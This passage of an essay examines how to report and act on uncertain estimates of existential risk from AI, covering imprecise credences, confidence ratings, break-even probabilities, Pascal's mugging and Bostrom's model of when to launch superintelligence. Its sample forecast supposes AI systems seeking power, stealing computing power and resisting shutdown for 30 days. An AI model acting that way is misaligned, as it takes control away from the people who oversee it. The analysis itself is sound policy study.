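Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then you would value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45, a precision you said the evidence couldn't support. You could narrow your range to 60–80% after rejecting Bet A, so that Bet B becomes attractive. But then choosing to wear a raincoat would also make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could judge the two choices as a sequence, but then you might have to accept Bet B only because you had rejected Bet A, even though that choice doesn't affect what Bet B pays.

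Some philosophers reject Elga's starting point. Isaac Levi accepted that a rational person may turn down both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness* a rule of choosing the option with the best worst case.

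Even if Elga is right, his argument is about how to choose, not what to publish. He allows that two people with the same evidence may rationally have different precise credences. So a forecaster can act on 5% and still tell other people that the evidence allows anything from 1% to 20%. Reporting both the 5% and the range would be most helpful.

Another option is to give no number, as Cosmos Institute recommends. Sienicki and Sienicki also decline to estimate the probability of extinction, instead examining what would have to fail at each stage. This is useful and avoids false precision. But a government with a limited budget still has to treat some dangers as more pressing than others. If its advisers refuse to say how likely each danger is, the public will find it harder to see what the advisers assumed.

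### Confidence as well as probability

Two analysts can both give a candidate a 50% chance of winning an election, one because a careful study found the race even and the other because he has never looked into it. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, propose that analysts report their confidence separately from the probability, by answering three questions:

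- How reliable is the evidence, and how much does the estimate depend on what the analyst assumed at the start?
- How wide is the range of reasonable opinion?
- How much could new information change the estimate?

The quality of the evidence can matter even when analysts are almost certain. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden had no real doubt that it was part of a weapons program, but he reported low confidence because he couldn't find its other parts, such as a plant for extracting the bomb material. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy on preemptive strikes required an imminent threat. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, by contrast, analysts believed that Saddam Hussein was pursuing nuclear weapons but had not made clear how much that belief depended on his past behavior.

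The third question matters most to someone who could wait before deciding. Suppose two forecasters both give a 5% chance of catastrophe. The first expects to give the same estimate next year. The second is waiting for the results of an experiment, and sees a 21% chance of raising the estimate to 20% and a 79% chance of lowering it to 1%. These possible estimates average to about 5%, as they must if the forecaster is consistent. A government that would act only above 10% has a reason to wait for the second forecaster's experiment, but would gain nothing by waiting for the first.

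Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed national security officials and found that each kind of confidence separately influenced how the officials judged high-stakes decisions. In another experiment, inexperienced people recruited online could distinguish the three kinds when they forecast political events. These results show that people can use the distinctions, but not that people's confidence ratings are accurate.

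Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts of existential risk from AI do badly on the first two questions because the evidence is poor and reasonable opinions differ widely.

They don't rate the third. Its answer may also be poor, at least for the next few years, because even one of the best questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' project would barely have narrowed the gap between skeptics and worried participants.

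### A forecast rewritten

"My p(doom) is 10%" leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge it. A more useful forecast might look like this, with invented numbers:

> If companies and governments keep the AI safety policies they had in October 2026, there is about a 6% chance that people will permanently lose control of their future to AI systems by the end of 2050. This includes extinction if AI systems cause it on their own, but not disasters that people deliberately cause with AI. The 6% is the product of three inputs: an 80% chance that someone builds AI systems better than experts at nearly all intellectual work, a 25% chance that such systems then seek power and their developers fail to stop them, and a 30% chance that people then never regain control. Trends in AI progress partly support the 80%, but the 25% and the 30% are stipulations. Setting all three inputs to their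 lowest reasonable values gives 0.15%, and setting them to their highest gives 40%. If an AI system steals computing power before the end of 2028 and keeps running for 30 days after its developer tries to shut it down, the estimate will rise to 20%. Otherwise, it will fall to 4%.

The last two figures assume that such a theft has a 40% chance in a world heading for this catastrophe and a 10% chance in any other. The forecaster should also publish the range for each input, so readers can see which ones matter.

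| Input | Range | Result at the low end | Result at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds the systems | 60–95% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| They seek power and developers fail to stop them | 5–60% | 1.2% | 14.4% |
| People never regain control | 5–70% | 1% | 14% |

Each row changes one input and leaves the others at their central values. Better forecasts of AI progress would hardly change this estimate, while better evidence on either of the other inputs could change it a lot. A reader who thinks people would almost certainly regain control can replace the 30% with 5% and get an estimate of 1%.

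The forecaster chose the ends of the range from 0.15% to 40%. It is not a confidence interval, because no data determine how likely the truth is to lie inside it. But readers learn much more from the range than from the 6% alone, so a newspaper with room for one sentence should print both the 6% and the range.

### The break-even probability

Sometimes a decision depends only on whether the risk is above a certain level. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and has probability *p*. A measure that costs *c* would reduce that probability by a fraction *r*, so *r* = 0.1 means cutting the risk by a tenth. The expected loss is *pL* without the measure and (1 − *r*)*pL* with it. The measure saves *rpL* on average, and it is worth its cost if this is more than *c*, which means

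*p* > *c* / (*rL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose we value the lives of 8 billion people at $1 million each, so *L* is $8 quadrillion. A measure that costs a thousandth of that, $8 trillion, and cuts the risk by a tenth has a break-even probability of 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. If the estimates of *p* run from 0.1% to 10%, they fall on both sides of 1%, so we can't use them to settle whether to adopt the measure.

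A measure that also cuts the risk by a tenth but costs $80 billion has a break-even probability of 0.01%. Every estimate from 0.1% to 10% is above this, so people who disagree by a factor of 100 should all support the measure, without needing to agree on p(doom) first.

They may still have to argue about *r*, which is often just as uncertain. If the risk is 0.1%, the $80 billion measure is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by at least 1%, to 0.099% or less. If the measure has no effect, no value of *p* can justify it, and if it makes the danger worse, a high *p* is a reason to oppose it.

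The formula also shows what probability people implicitly assume when they refuse to state one. A government that accepts these values of *L* and *r* but rejects the $80 billion measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.01%. Critics can then ask why it is confident that the risk is that low.

### When the estimates fall on both sides

Suppose governments acting together must choose between doing nothing, running a small program that costs $80 billion and cuts the risk by a twentieth, and running a large program that costs $8 trillion and cuts it by a tenth. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected loss that remains, in trillions of dollars.

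| Risk without a program | Do nothing | Small program | Large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 7.7 | 15.2 |
| 1% | 80 | 76.1 | 80 |
| 10% | 800 | 760.1 | 728 |

The small program is best if the risk is 0.1% or 1%, and the large one is best if it is 10%. They are equally good at a risk of about 2%.

The standard approach is to maximize *expected value*. Governments would use their best single estimate of the risk, which should be a mean rather than a median, and choose the option with the lowest total expected cost. They would choose the small program if the estimate is 1.5% and the large one if it is 2.5%. This gives a clear answer, but it lets a stipulated difference of one percentage point decide how to spend nearly $8 trillion.

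Expected value can also let tiny probabilities of vast losses dominate every decision, a problem known as *Pascal's mugging*, which Cosmos Institute mentions. In one version, a mugger without a weapon asks for the $100 in your wallet and promises to bring you a quadrillion dollars tomorrow. Even if you think there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, a trillionth of a quadrillion dollars is $1,000, so handing over the $100 has a positive expected value. If you think the chance is lower, he can promise enough money to make the expected value positive again.

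Estimates of existential risk can work the same way if *L* includes everyone who might ever live. Counting 8 quadrillion future people would multiply *L* by a million and lower the large program's break-even probability from 1% to one in 100 million. Almost any p(doom) would then justify the program, and evidence about the risk would hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else.

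We could avoid the mugging by putting a limit on *L* or by ignoring very small probabilities, but neither is entirely satisfactory. A person who ignores every danger below one in a million would ignore a thousand separate dangers just under that level, which together add up to about one in a thousand. But Pascal's mugging is not an objection to taking a 1% risk seriously. People insure their houses against fire, which is less likely than that in any given year.

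*Worst-case rules* select the option that does best at the most harmful probability in the range, so they don't need a best estimate. In the table that is the 10% row, so governments would choose the large program. But the choice depends entirely on the top of the range, and anyone can change it by persuading governments to include a more pessimistic estimate. These rules would also favor spending $8 trillion even if nearly all the evidence pointed to 0.1%. Elga's objection applies to them too. With a range of 10% to 80%, both of his bets lose money on average in the worst case, so a person who judges them one at a time would reject both.

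In *robust decision making*, analysts test each option under many different assumptions and look for one that does acceptably well in most of them. The small program is robust because it beats doing nothing in every row. But analysts still have to judge what counts as acceptable. If the risk is really 10%, choosing the small program over the large one costs about $32 trillion. Counting the rows in which an option does well also amounts to treating the rows as equally likely, so adding more rows with low risks would make the small program look better.

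Governments can also take *reversible steps that provide information*. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that the true risk is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 0.1%. The mean is about 2.1%, so expected value narrowly favors the large program. If a study could first reveal the true risk, they could switch to the small program if it was 0.1%, saving about $7.5 trillion. They think this has an 80% chance of happening, so the study is worth about $6 trillion to them.

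Cosmos Institute's essay recommends something similar without the numbers. Institutions would fund several approaches at once, start with the cheapest reversible ones, set thresholds for observable harm, and require visible progress before committing more money. This is sensible advice, but it depends on useful information arriving in time. A study doesn't help show whether the risk is 10% or 0.1% if its results are equally likely in both cases. Some steps are also less reversible than they look. A company can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a government that waits for clearer evidence may no longer be able to act on it.

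### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how long to wait before launching a superintelligent AI if the risk is anywhere from 1% to 99%, without trying to decide what the risk is. He begins his argument by comparing the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

In his simplest model, people alive today can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries die each year, which at a constant rate gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

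(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives instead, the cut-off is 33%.

Bostrom then considers delaying AI while researchers make it safer. The table, based on figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the best delay for different initial risks. Research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year in the first two columns of results and by 50% a year in the last. In the middle column, each year of life also counts for 3% less than the year before.

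| Initial risk | 10% safer each year | 10% safer, with discounting | 50% safer each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 5% | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 99% | 15.9 years | 17.8 years | 4.9 years |

The length of each delay depends on how much risk research removes while people continue to die of ordinary causes, at a rate of about 2.5% a year. At an initial risk of 1%, a year of research lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. At an initial risk of 50%, the first year lowers it by five percentage points. In the first column of results, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

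If research halves the risk every year, the best delay is between 2.6 and 4.9 years for any initial risk from 20% to 99%. People who disagree strongly about p(doom) could then almost agree about how long to wait. But if research cuts a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately if future years are not discounted and to wait 29 years if they are. In that case, how we value future years matters more than most disagreements about the risk.

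Bostrom's choice to count only people who are already alive is another value judgment, and it matters even more. He notes that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. And a person who wants to live a long time may still refuse a gamble with a 97% chance of immediate death and a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. Bostrom allows for this in a later model, in which extra years are worth less to people who already expect to live long.

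A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as support for speeding up AI, even though the reader thought it assumed away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he doesn't claim that counting only existing people is correct, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But for many settings of the model, Bostrom himself recommends moving quickly until someone can build superintelligence and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

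### Policies that help at any level of risk

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments avoid relying on any one estimate by choosing policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

The break-even formula shows what this requires. If a measure also brings ordinary benefits worth *b*, it pays when

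*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*rL*)

Suppose an $80 billion program to protect computer systems would prevent $100 billion of ordinary crime. Since this benefit exceeds the cost, the program is worth doing even if the chance of an AI catastrophe is zero. If the program prevented only $60 billion of crime but also cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the break-even probability of catastrophe would be 0.0025%, a quarter of what it would be if the program prevented no crime.

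One reader replied that governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high. This is a good point, because a policy can help if the risk is low but do harm if it is high. Suppose a subsidy for faster AI development would bring $800 billion in net benefits but raise the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth of its current level. If the risk is 0.1%, the increase has an average cost of $80 billion, so the subsidy is well worth having. If the risk is 10%, the average cost is $8 trillion, ten times the benefits.

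Policies that pass both tests are the easiest to defend, and governments should usually adopt them first. But if the risk is high, they may not be enough, just as the small program was not the best choice at 10%. Governments would still have to decide whether to adopt expensive restrictions that are worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%, which requires some view of how likely the catastrophe is.
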